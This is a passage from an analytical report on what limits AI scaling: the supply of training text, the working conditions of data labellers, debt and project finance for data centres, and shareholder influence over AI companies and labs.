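That is less than 5 percent of the effective stock. If the compute for the largest runs quadrupled every year from the end of 2026, the text needed would double every year and reach 400 trillion tokens in mid-2031. Labs often train smaller models on more text because they are cheaper to run. With five times as much text per parameter, the text needed would reach 400 trillion tokens earlier, in spring 2030.

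Repeating text makes up for a shortage of new text only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which using text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but the gains from further repetition faded quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that too much repetition made small models worse, because they fitted their training text too closely. Other training methods can delay this problem. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also cites a study in which a mixture with about 30 percent rephrased text made training five to ten times faster.

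Developers may not be able to use all the text they can find. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that websites had fully closed off more than 28 percent of the most important sources in one widely used dataset. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Developers can replace some of what they lose by paying for licensed text and scanned books.

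Paid writers couldn't replace the web as a source of training text. At five cents a word, 18 trillion tokens of new text would cost about $720 billion. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that paying people to write the training text of 64 models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, even at low wages. AI developers can afford human data because they pay for only a tiny part of the human writing they use.

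### Trauma, pay and employment status

The best-known complaints come from Kenya. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers at the outsourcing company Sama had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. One worker described recurring visions after reading a passage about child abuse. Sama said it offered counselling, but the workers told TIME it didn't help enough. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate.

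Medical evidence of harm is stronger for a related job, content moderation. A Kenyan doctor diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had removed harmful posts from Facebook. They had joined a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so the number doesn't show how common the disorder was among all moderators. Most data workers never see such material.

American disputes are more often about employment status. Freelancers generally have no right to overtime pay or the minimum wage, and they pay for their own equipment. Workers sued Scale in December 2024 and Surge in May 2025, alleging that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors. Other workers sued Scale in January 2025 over psychological harm. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with wage law but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

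If data companies lost such cases, data would probably become more expensive but not scarce. If contractors receive two thirds of the $7 billion that data companies take in, and making them employees raised that cost by 25 percent, the companies would pay about $1.2 billion more a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute in less than two weeks. The increase would matter far more to the data companies if they couldn't pass it on, since Mercor's share would use up about half of its gross profit.

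General raters have had little protection when demand changed. In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could replace them. The same month, xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers, a third of its annotation team, and said it would hire ten times as many specialists. Two months later, Mercor ended a project for Meta with around 5,000 workers and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

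Workers have started to organise. More than 150 people voted to form the African Content Moderators Union in Nairobi in 2023, and Kenyan data workers later founded the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay, contracts and mental-health support. Some of Google's raters joined the Alphabet Workers Union, and two filed complaints with the federal labour board over their dismissal. Freelancers who work from home and may not know one another are hard to organise, especially when a company can send the same task to another country.

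The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, could give some of these workers more power. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A person, not just software, must also decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account.

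The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so a platform could move simple labelling elsewhere. Work that requires knowledge of German tax law or fluent Finnish would be much harder to move. The directive is therefore more likely to raise the price of European expertise than to reduce the total supply of labels. It is too new to have had a measurable effect.

### Has a dispute cut off a lab's supply?

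No publicly known strike or lawsuit by data workers has delayed a leading AI model. The nearest case came in February 2022, when the supplier Sama decided to end its work for OpenAI eight months early. OpenAI had also asked Sama to collect violent and sexual images, and some that Sama delivered were illegal in the United States. Sama withdrew because of this content, not because its workers went on strike. OpenAI still released ChatGPT nine months later. The contracts were worth only about $200,000, so OpenAI could do without them fairly easily.

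Security and ownership issues have caused larger interruptions. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack on the company in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor's customers at that time included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), and its sales kept growing. Meta could use Scale or other suppliers, and OpenAI could turn to Scale's competitors when it left Scale.

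In 2024, Scale's labelling platform Remotasks abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya and several other countries. A local strike would do little harm to a company that can do this without running short of labels. A boycott by specialists would be harder to work around. If most of the 40 willing experts in the earlier example refused to work for one lab, that lab could lose its supply of new tasks in their field for months, though the rest of its training would continue.

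## Can lenders and investors speed up or slow the building?

Lenders and investors speed up AI building by funding data centres before they earn revenue, and slow it by asking for higher interest or stricter terms. So far they have mostly sped it up. In late 2026 the largest technology companies could still borrow record sums at slightly higher rates, while weaker developers paid much higher ones. One lender's refusal rarely stops a project, but most lenders may refuse at once if the project lacks a permit.

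### Who pays

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mainly from the profits of their other businesses. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion. They plan to spend up to $740 billion in total in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta no longer bring in enough cash from their operations to cover their capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after such purchases, was minus $9.1 billion. Meta's free cash flow had fallen 91 percent year on year in the second quarter, as The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for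 AI* reported, and by October it was negative too.

The same outlet reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't a forecast for any one year. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion of commitments that seven companies don't record as debt on their balance sheets, plus $770 billion of debt and leases that they do. The two $3 trillion figures overlap heavily.

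Borrowing fills much of the gap. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt. That was a problem for bonds* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of new hyperscaler debt by early November, above the $250 billion it had forecast for all of 2026, and expects $440 billion in 2027. Bank of America expects most of the growth in AI borrowing in 2027 to come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds.

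| Source of money | Who takes the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | Existing shareholders | Amazon's $42.4 billion in one quarter |
| Bonds | Pension funds, insurers, bond funds | $296 billion from hyperscalers in 2026 |
| Project loans | Banks, and whoever buys the loans from them | $18 billion for an Oracle site in New Mexico |
| Leases | A developer builds, a tenant promises rent | Oracle's lease on that site |
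| Chip suppliers | Nvidia | A 2025 plan to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI |
| Sovereign funds | Governments, mostly in the Gulf | Abu Dhabi's MGX, a partner in an AI infrastructure fund |
| Share sales | New shareholders | Anthropic's $81 billion offering |

Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. If all $81 billion from the sale went to the company, it would cover two years of compute at the rate of the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the money would last less than one year.

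### From a refused permit to a discounted loan

Many data centres rely on project finance, in which lenders expect repayment from the income of one site. It accounts for 58 percent of the $105.3 billion of North American data-centre debt in EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026). A site without power or permits has no income, so the lenders check for both:

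1. The developer secures land, applies for permits and arranges a power supply.
2. It signs a tenant whose rent will repay the loan.
3. Banks review the permits, the zoning, the technical plans and the tenant's credit.
4. They release the money in instalments, and before each one the builder has to show that the project still meets their conditions.

Many lenders now hold back money until a developer shows it can overcome local obstacles (Goldberg, *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects*, 2026). Bank of America's head of infrastructure finance counts community support, along with permits, as part of a project's readiness (Idaho Business Review, *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition*, 2026). The data-centre company CyrusOne can use part of a $9.7 billion credit line for new construction only when it has all the permits and leases.

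A delay can also hurt a loan that banks have already made. The credit-rating agency S&P studied 146 delayed or cancelled American projects in October and linked about three quarters of them to local opposition, according to 董, in *警告“下调评级”数据中心，标普要给AI债务危机“火上浇油*. S&P warned that a late developer may have to cut the tenant's rent or lose the tenant, but found that the effect on credit ratings had been limited so far.

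About 20 banks lent $18 billion to Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, in late 2025 and planned to sell the debt on to other investors, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). State regulators then twice refused the gas pipeline for the campus's power plant, which pushed the pipeline's planned completion back to February 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026).

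By 18 September, banks were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of $1.6 to $2 billion. Six days later, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control had prevented it from meeting the contract. Oracle can't end the lease, but the notice lets it pay a lower rent for longer (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026).

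It is hard to tell how much of the discount came from the pipeline. 钛媒体 blames local opposition in the headline of *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, points to Oracle's heavy borrowing and S&P's July downgrade of the company to one step above junk, the grade for risky debt. Both problems were public before the loan's price fell.

The discount didn't stop construction, because the banks had already committed the money. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that the developers still hadn't started the power plant in October because they were waiting for a state air permit. The discount matters more for the next project, because banks that can't sell an old loan have less room to make a new one, and investors who can buy Jupiter's debt at 90 cents on the dollar will want a similar return elsewhere.

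### What one percentage point costs

An extra percentage point of interest on a $35 billion, one-gigawatt site costs $350 million a year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue works out at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of its computing capacity. If the site earns that much, the extra interest takes about 3.5 percent of its revenue.

The effect on profit is much larger. In Epoch AI's model, such a site costs $8.5 billion a year, which would leave a profit of $1.5 billion.

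| Extra interest | Cost a year | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.50 billion |
| 0.71 points | $0.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1 point | $0.35 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 4 points | $1.40 billion | $0.10 billion |

The second row uses an actual gap in borrowing rates. In early November, AI companies with good credit ratings paid 1.48 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, while other well-rated companies paid 0.77 points more, according to MarketWatch. A hyperscaler can absorb that difference, but a developer that borrows at 10 percent when a hyperscaler borrows at 6 percent would lose nearly all of its profit.

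Developers and smaller cloud companies sold $37 billion of junk bonds for American data centres in the first ten months of 2026, over four times the 2025 total, and yields reached double digits, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026). Even a strong tenant doesn't always secure a developer good terms. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to make big concessions to bond investors in September. Expensive credit therefore tends to shift building to the largest companies before it reduces the total by much.

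### Why investors pay in stages

Edelman and Ho expect investors to wait for one site's results before they pay for the next. To see why they might, suppose a company could build three sites at $35 billion each, with a 60 percent chance that demand is strong and each site is worth $50 billion, and a 40 percent chance that demand is weak and each is worth $20 billion.

- Building all three at once has an expected profit of 3 × (0.6 × $15 billion − 0.4 × $15 billion) = $9 billion.
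- Building one, and the other two only if demand is strong, has an expected profit of $3 billion + 0.6 × 2 × $15 billion = $21 billion.

Waiting earns the company an extra $12 billion here, but only if no rival takes its customers in the meantime. If competition cut the value of the two later sites to $40 billion each, the staged plan would also earn $9 billion, so the company would gain nothing by waiting. Meta probably began Hyperion before its previous site was running because it feared losing customers to a rival. Lenders have less reason to hurry. They get the same interest however well the site does, so they care more about avoiding a loss.

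Under its 2025 plan for OpenAI, Nvidia would also have invested the $100 billion in stages, as each gigawatt of its systems came into use, but the plan was only a letter of intent.

### If money became scarce

A moderate credit squeeze would slow the growth in spending but not stop it. The five largest American cloud companies plan to spend over $750 billion in 2026, and forecasts for 2027 exceed $1.1 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs. If the companies could raise only half of the $440 billion of debt that Goldman expects, and found no other money, they would still spend about $880 billion, which is 17 percent more than in 2026 instead of 47 percent more. If they couldn't borrow at all, spending would fall to about $660 billion, 12 percent less than in 2026. The real drop would probably be smaller, since some of the new debt replaces old debt and the companies could cut share buybacks.

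In late 2026, most of the evidence suggested that lenders were still lending but had become more selective. *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that S&P expects credit to remain available in 2027, but expects weaker borrowers to pay more and lose access sooner. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) writes that lenders increasingly prefer completed projects, faster repayment and stronger leases. Brill, who manages bonds for Invesco, an investment company that may hold some of this debt, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If that is right, construction will depend most on lenders over the next two years.

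Oracle is the most exposed of the large companies. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost 0.8 percent of the amount insured per year in November 2025, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), and about 1.77 percent the following April, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Dubitsky (2026), a critic who considers Oracle's credit rating far too generous, writes in *AI Patient Zero* that the price was around 3 percent by 12 November 2026. Dubitsky also calculates that OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the $664 billion that customers have promised Oracle. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. If its investors stopped covering that gap, Oracle could lose the rent it needs to pay for its own leases, and the banks that finance sites like Jupiter would be the next exposed to losses.

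A fall in share prices would hurt labs more directly than hyperscalers. A lab that needs to raise $80 billion has to sell twice as many shares if the price halves, so its owners may prefer to build less. A hyperscaler such as Alphabet loses no cash when its shares fall, but its managers may still respond. Morales reported for Tom's Hardware that Alphabet's share price dropped in the summer, after the company spent more than it made in a quarter for the first time since going public.

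On 5 November, after the elections, the S&P 500 and Nasdaq share indexes suffered record losses in market value, partly because investors feared that the winners would restrict data centres. Prices partly recovered the next day. One fund manager told MarketWatch that he expected building to slow, but the same number of data centres to be built in the end.

### Money for turbines, memory and labellers

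Investors can also ease the other limits on AI growth by paying for new factories and power plants. Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025) describes the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a fund for data centres and energy facilities whose partners include Microsoft, BlackRock, Nvidia and xAI. In October 2025 the investment company Brookfield agreed to invest up to $5 billion in sites powered by Bloom Energy's fuel cells. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on its transformer plant in Virginia, and some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory production lines.

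Large deals don't always add supply. The AI Infrastructure Partnership and its allies agreed in 2025 to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which already owned its sites. The new owners may expand faster, but the purchase alone adds no computing capacity. Meta's payment for its stake in Scale also went mostly to existing shareholders. Mercor's $750 million is more likely to pay for growth.

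### Does one investor's refusal matter?

One investor's refusal usually matters little, because another can take its place. The Motley Fool (2025) reported in December that the investment firm Blue Owl had walked away from a $10 billion deal for Oracle's data centre in Michigan. The developer called the report "unequivocally false", and Blackstone was reportedly in talks to step in, according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle's race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. By April the project had sold a $14 billion note to other investors. Construction had already begun despite local opposition, and there is no sign that the opposition caused Blue Owl's exit.

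Economists have studied the same question for investors who refuse to hold shares in polluting companies. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001), Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner use a model to show how such a boycott can work. The remaining investors have to hold more of the polluters' shares than they would like, so they demand a higher return, which raises the companies' cost of capital. A company cleans up if this increase is more than the cost of cleaning up. With realistic settings in the model, boycotters need to control more than 20 percent of all invested money before any company changes.

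Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), conclude that the effect of existing boycotts is too small to change what companies build. A simplified version of their calculation, for shares that are as volatile as the market, is:

extra return = *m* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *w* × (1 − *r*²)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds, *b* is the boycotters' share of all wealth, *w* is the targeted companies' share of the market, and *r* is the correlation between those companies' shares and the rest of the market. A high correlation weakens a boycott because the remaining investors can offset the extra risk by selling similar shares.

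Suppose *m* is 5 percentage points, AI companies make up 30 percent of the market and the correlation is 0.8. A boycott by investors with a tenth of all wealth would raise the cost of capital by 0.06 points, or $21 million a year on a $35 billion site. If the boycotters held half of all wealth, the increase would be 0.54 points, or $189 million a year. AI companies with good credit ratings already pay 0.71 points more than others on their bonds, and they borrowed more in 2026 than Goldman had forecast.

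The theory assumes that many investors can easily buy what others refuse, which is less true of a very large loan to one site. The 20 banks behind Jupiter lent an average of $900 million each. If five had refused, the other 15 would have needed to lend an average of $1.2 billion each, and banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower. A refusal can also matter when the developer has little time to find a replacement, or when the investor supplies more than money, as Nvidia does with chips.

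Lenders have the most influence when they all refuse for the same reason. If one pension fund declines a sound project on ethical grounds, others can still finance it, but a missing air permit makes the project riskier for every lender. Opponents who want to cut off a data centre's finance may therefore achieve more at a permit hearing than by persuading a single bank to withdraw.

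## Can shareholders change how AI companies treat communities and workers?

Shareholders have had little visible effect so far on where AI companies build or how they treat the people affected. From the start of 2025 to early December 2026, shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft voted down every proposal on data centres or human rights that came to a vote, and most of these proposals asked only for a report. Investors have had more success changing how the companies govern themselves.

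### What an owner can do

An investor usually starts with private talks, because managers can then change course without appearing to give in. If the talks fail, the investor can file a shareholder proposal, a resolution of up to 500 words that the company prints on the ballot for its annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, but the investor can offer to withdraw the proposal in return for concessions. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed a proposal asking Microsoft to keep shareholders' right to put items on the ballot. According to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, Microsoft settled by agreeing to keep that right through 2027.

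Shareholders can also vote against directors. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) describes how a group of investors campaigned against Amazon directors in 2026 after the company kept proposals off its ballot. These votes threaten a director's job but don't make clear which policy the voters dislike.

Shareholder lawsuits mostly protect shareholders' own money. A Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft in June 2026, accusing it of hiding rising AI costs and slower growth at Azure, its cloud business, before a fall in the share price cut the company's market value by $357 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending*). A win for the fund would not benefit people who live beside a data centre.

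### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most of the data-centre proposals asked how a company would keep its climate promises while using much more electricity. The fund manager Trillium (2026) pointed out that Alphabet had promised to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but they had risen 51 percent by 2024. To meet that target, Alphabet would have to cut them by two thirds in six years, or about 17 percent a year. The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow (*Vote Yes*, 2026) made a similar case about Amazon, which planned to spend $200 billion on AI in 2026.

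The results below come mainly from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a review by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting; from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026); and from Microsoft.

| Meeting | Filer or lead campaigner | Subject of the report requested | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | Climate commitments and data centres | 20.1% | – |
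| Amazon, 2026 | As You Sow | Climate commitments and data centres | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Trillium | Climate commitments and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Inspire Investing | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | An individual shareholder | Data centres in countries with serious human rights concerns | 27.5% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | About 60 investors | Whether Microsoft's human rights checks work | 26.3% | – |

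ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals*, compiled by a coalition of mostly faith-based investors, puts the first vote higher, at 23.2 percent. At Meta, a climate proposal like the one at Alphabet won 6.9 percent.

The boards opposed these proposals. Alphabet's board said its reports already covered climate plans and water. As You Sow has also asked Microsoft for a climate plan for its AI data centres, in *Microsoft Corp* (2026).

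Average shareholder support for AI-related proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Support has also fallen for proposals on working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. One won 44 percent in 2022, and a similar proposal won 22 percent in 2025, GeekWire (2025) reported.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on human rights checks on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the investors who filed the proposal now hold over $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. That is still a tiny stake in a company worth trillions of dollars.

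### When the founders hold the votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders own almost all of Class B, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7 percent of the votes.

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B share voted against the shareholder proposals. For the climate proposal, in millions of votes:

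- All votes: 907 ÷ 12,370 = 7.3 percent
- Without Class B: 907 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 22.6 percent

The second figure is the maximum possible outside support, and the true share was lower if some Class B holders voted for the proposal or didn't vote. Removing Mark Zuckerberg's votes in the same way gives 22.3 percent support for Meta's climate proposal, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*. The climate proposals would therefore have failed even without the founders' votes.

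The founders' votes did defeat the proposals to give every share an equal vote. Alphabet's proposal won 31.1 percent of all votes but an estimated 96 percent of those cast by other shareholders. At Meta, the figures were 26.5 percent and an estimated 85 percent.

Shares with extra votes can also stop a losing proposal from coming back. Under current rules, a company may exclude a repeated proposal if its latest vote was below 5 percent after one vote in recent years, 15 percent after two or 25 percent after three. A climate proposal at Alphabet won 8.2 percent in 2025 and 7.3 percent in 2026, so the company can probably exclude it in 2027. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal should still qualify for resubmission, but it mistakenly applies the 15 percent threshold after a third vote rather than a second. Without the Class B votes, the proposal would probably have met that threshold.

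### Did the companies change anything?

Amazon changed its climate policy after a shareholder campaign in 2019. Employees who owned shares had proposed a company-wide climate plan, which won about 30 percent of the vote that May. In September, one day before a planned staff walkout over climate, Amazon promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. Many of the same people were behind the proposal and the walkout, so the vote's effect is hard to separate from the walkout's.

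Press reports probably mattered more than investors in Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military's use of its technology. Microsoft's first review found no misuse. It began a second review after journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store surveillance data on Palestinians. In September 2025, it cut off some of the unit's services. Shareholders didn't vote until December. Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026, which Investor Advocates for Social Justice considers inadequate. The 26 percent vote may have added pressure to publish, but Microsoft had promised to share its findings before the vote took place.

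*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits another proposal with getting Alphabet to act before the vote, but shareholders had brought about the change through an antitrust lawsuit that had little to do with AI. A Canadian church pension plan wanted the board's audit committee to be responsible for AI, and Alphabet replied that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Alphabet had agreed to create such a committee months earlier to settle the lawsuit.

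Investors do not yet appear to have changed where any company builds a data centre. The individual shareholder whose proposal won 27.5 percent of the vote at Microsoft was concerned about the company's expansion in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar records, according to GeekWire. In October 2026, Investor Advocates for Social Justice still listed the Saudi site among its complaints.

Companies have made more promises to American towns, but probably mostly because of local opposition and pressure from politicians. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to protect other customers from higher bills, to stop asking for local property-tax breaks and to publish its water use by region. By then, residents had blocked or delayed many projects, and President Trump had publicly demanded that technology companies pay their own way. The two shareholder proposals that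 won the most support at Microsoft a month earlier concerned human rights abroad.

Investors may still have reinforced that pressure in private. Testing this would require comparing companies that face similar local opposition but different shareholder demands, and nobody seems to have done so.

### The missing proposal on data workers

Shareholders at these four companies have voted on training data, but not on the pay or safety of the people who label it. NLPC asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly. Its request was mainly about where the data comes from and how the companies use it. The proposal won about 12 percent of the vote at Alphabet and 10 percent at Meta, or an estimated 38 and 33 percent without the founders' votes. A proposal for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI at Amazon won 0.001 percent, according to Glass Lewis.

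Investors could use an existing standard for data labour. In 2022, Google's DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, described guidelines for DeepMind's own projects, including pay above the local living wage, a trial before a large project starts and a regular way for workers to raise problems. A shareholder could ask Alphabet to apply these guidelines to every contractor and publish the results of independent checks. Contractors matter most, as the 2025 dismissals at Google's contractor GlobalLogic showed.

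Mercor and Surge are private, so the public can't buy their shares and file proposals. Shareholders can influence them only through customers such as Meta, which could make better pay or counselling for workers a condition of its contracts. This would cost the customer little, because data labour is a small part of its AI spending.

### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

On 16 September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires US companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals. The SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final decision could come before most companies' 2027 meetings, according to McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026).

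SEC staff had already stopped answering most companies that asked whether they could leave out a shareholder proposal. Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent* (2026) reports that the staff paused most of these replies in November 2025 and made the pause permanent in August 2026.

Amazon's ballot suggests that the pause mattered. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed to five of the exclusions, filers withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says that exclusions across the market stayed in line with earlier years and led to only six lawsuits, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Amazon is a single company, so its results can differ from the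 market's. The small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that the other exclusions were fair, because suing costs far more than filing a proposal.

Without the rule, the right to put a proposal on the ballot would depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote. Managers could also cast shareholders' votes on some proposals left off the ballot, unless a shareholder ticked a box to stop them. The SEC estimates savings of about $49,000 per proposal. Amazon would spend that much on AI every eight seconds at its planned 2026 rate. McRitchie, who opposes the plan, objects that the SEC put no value on the benefits of proposals.

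### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately limit their investors' power. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company but kept the power to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent and did not have that power.

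Investors can have influence without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with almost no warning to Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Microsoft's influence came from its money and computers, which an ordinary shareholder doesn't have.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the number of directors the trust elects would rise in stages to a majority of the board, and shareholders could override the arrangement only by a very large majority. Under that design, investors who bought $81 billion of shares in November 2026 can't choose most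 of the directors.

The new shareholders also can't file proposals yet. Rule 14a-8 requires an investor to have held $25,000 of shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. Someone who first bought in the November sale has to wait until late 2027, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

The trust may protect Anthropic from pressure for quick profits, but its purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, so a town near a data centre has no special claim on the trustees. A shareholder who objected to the New Carlisle site would probably have more direct influence at Amazon, which owns the site, than at Anthropic, which only uses it.

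### Why voting might work better than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales argue in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that investors who care about harm should usually keep their shares and vote. Selling does little, because less concerned investors can buy the shares. A vote matters only when it decides the result, so each investor can assume theirs will and ask whether the change is worth making.

Suppose cleaner cooling would cost a company *C* and spare its neighbours harm worth *H*. An investor owns a share *s* of the company and gives other people's gains and losses a weight λ compared with their own. In a simplified version of the argument, the investor votes for the cooling if:

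λ × (*H* − (1 − *s*) × *C*) > *s* × *C*

The left side is the weighted gain to everyone else, after the other shareholders have paid their part. The right side is what the investor pays.

Suppose the cooling costs $100 million and prevents $150 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company pays $100, and votes yes if λ, the weight they give to other people's gains and losses relative to their own, is above 0.0002 percent. Someone who owns 5 percent pays $5 million and votes yes only if λ is above 9 percent. Small shareholders therefore need to care only a little about others to vote for a change that does more good than it costs.

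Shareholder voting works if most votes belong to investors who care at least slightly about others, who spread their money over many companies, and whose votes the company has to follow. Alphabet and Meta don't meet these conditions, because founders with large stakes decide the votes. Amazon and Microsoft come closer, but proposals there are usually advisory, and fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers. If most investors are purely selfish, Broccardo and colleagues find that selling shares works better than voting, though neither usually gives the best result for society.

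Some of the 82 percent who didn't back the climate report at Amazon may care about emissions but think the report would achieve nothing, because a report prevents no emissions by itself. The 18 percent vote therefore doesn't prove that the rest are selfish. A binding vote on a specific measure, such as dry cooling, would test the theory much better.

### Do shareholders want slower building?

Many shareholders seem more worried that AI companies will build too little. At one Amazon meeting, a shareholder asked about reports that the company was pulling back on data centres. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, replied, "We have no plans to reduce our AI investment," according to GeekWire. Other shareholders worry about overspending, as the lawsuit against Microsoft suggests, but they are trying to protect their returns, and doing so may or may not help a data centre's neighbours.

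Investors who own shares in almost every company have a reason to look beyond any one company's profits. The climate proposal in *2026 Alphabet* argues that climate damage could lower the returns of long-term diversified investors, so when one company pollutes, they may lose money on their other shares.

That argument applies to some local harms better than others. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the cost of the July 2026 capacity auction to data centres. If listed companies pay half of that through their electricity bills and households pay the rest, a fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company bears about $32 million. If listed data-centre owners had to pay the whole amount, the fund would bear $63 million, because companies it owns would be paying the households' half too. A fund that cares only about returns would therefore prefer that households pay part of the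 bill.

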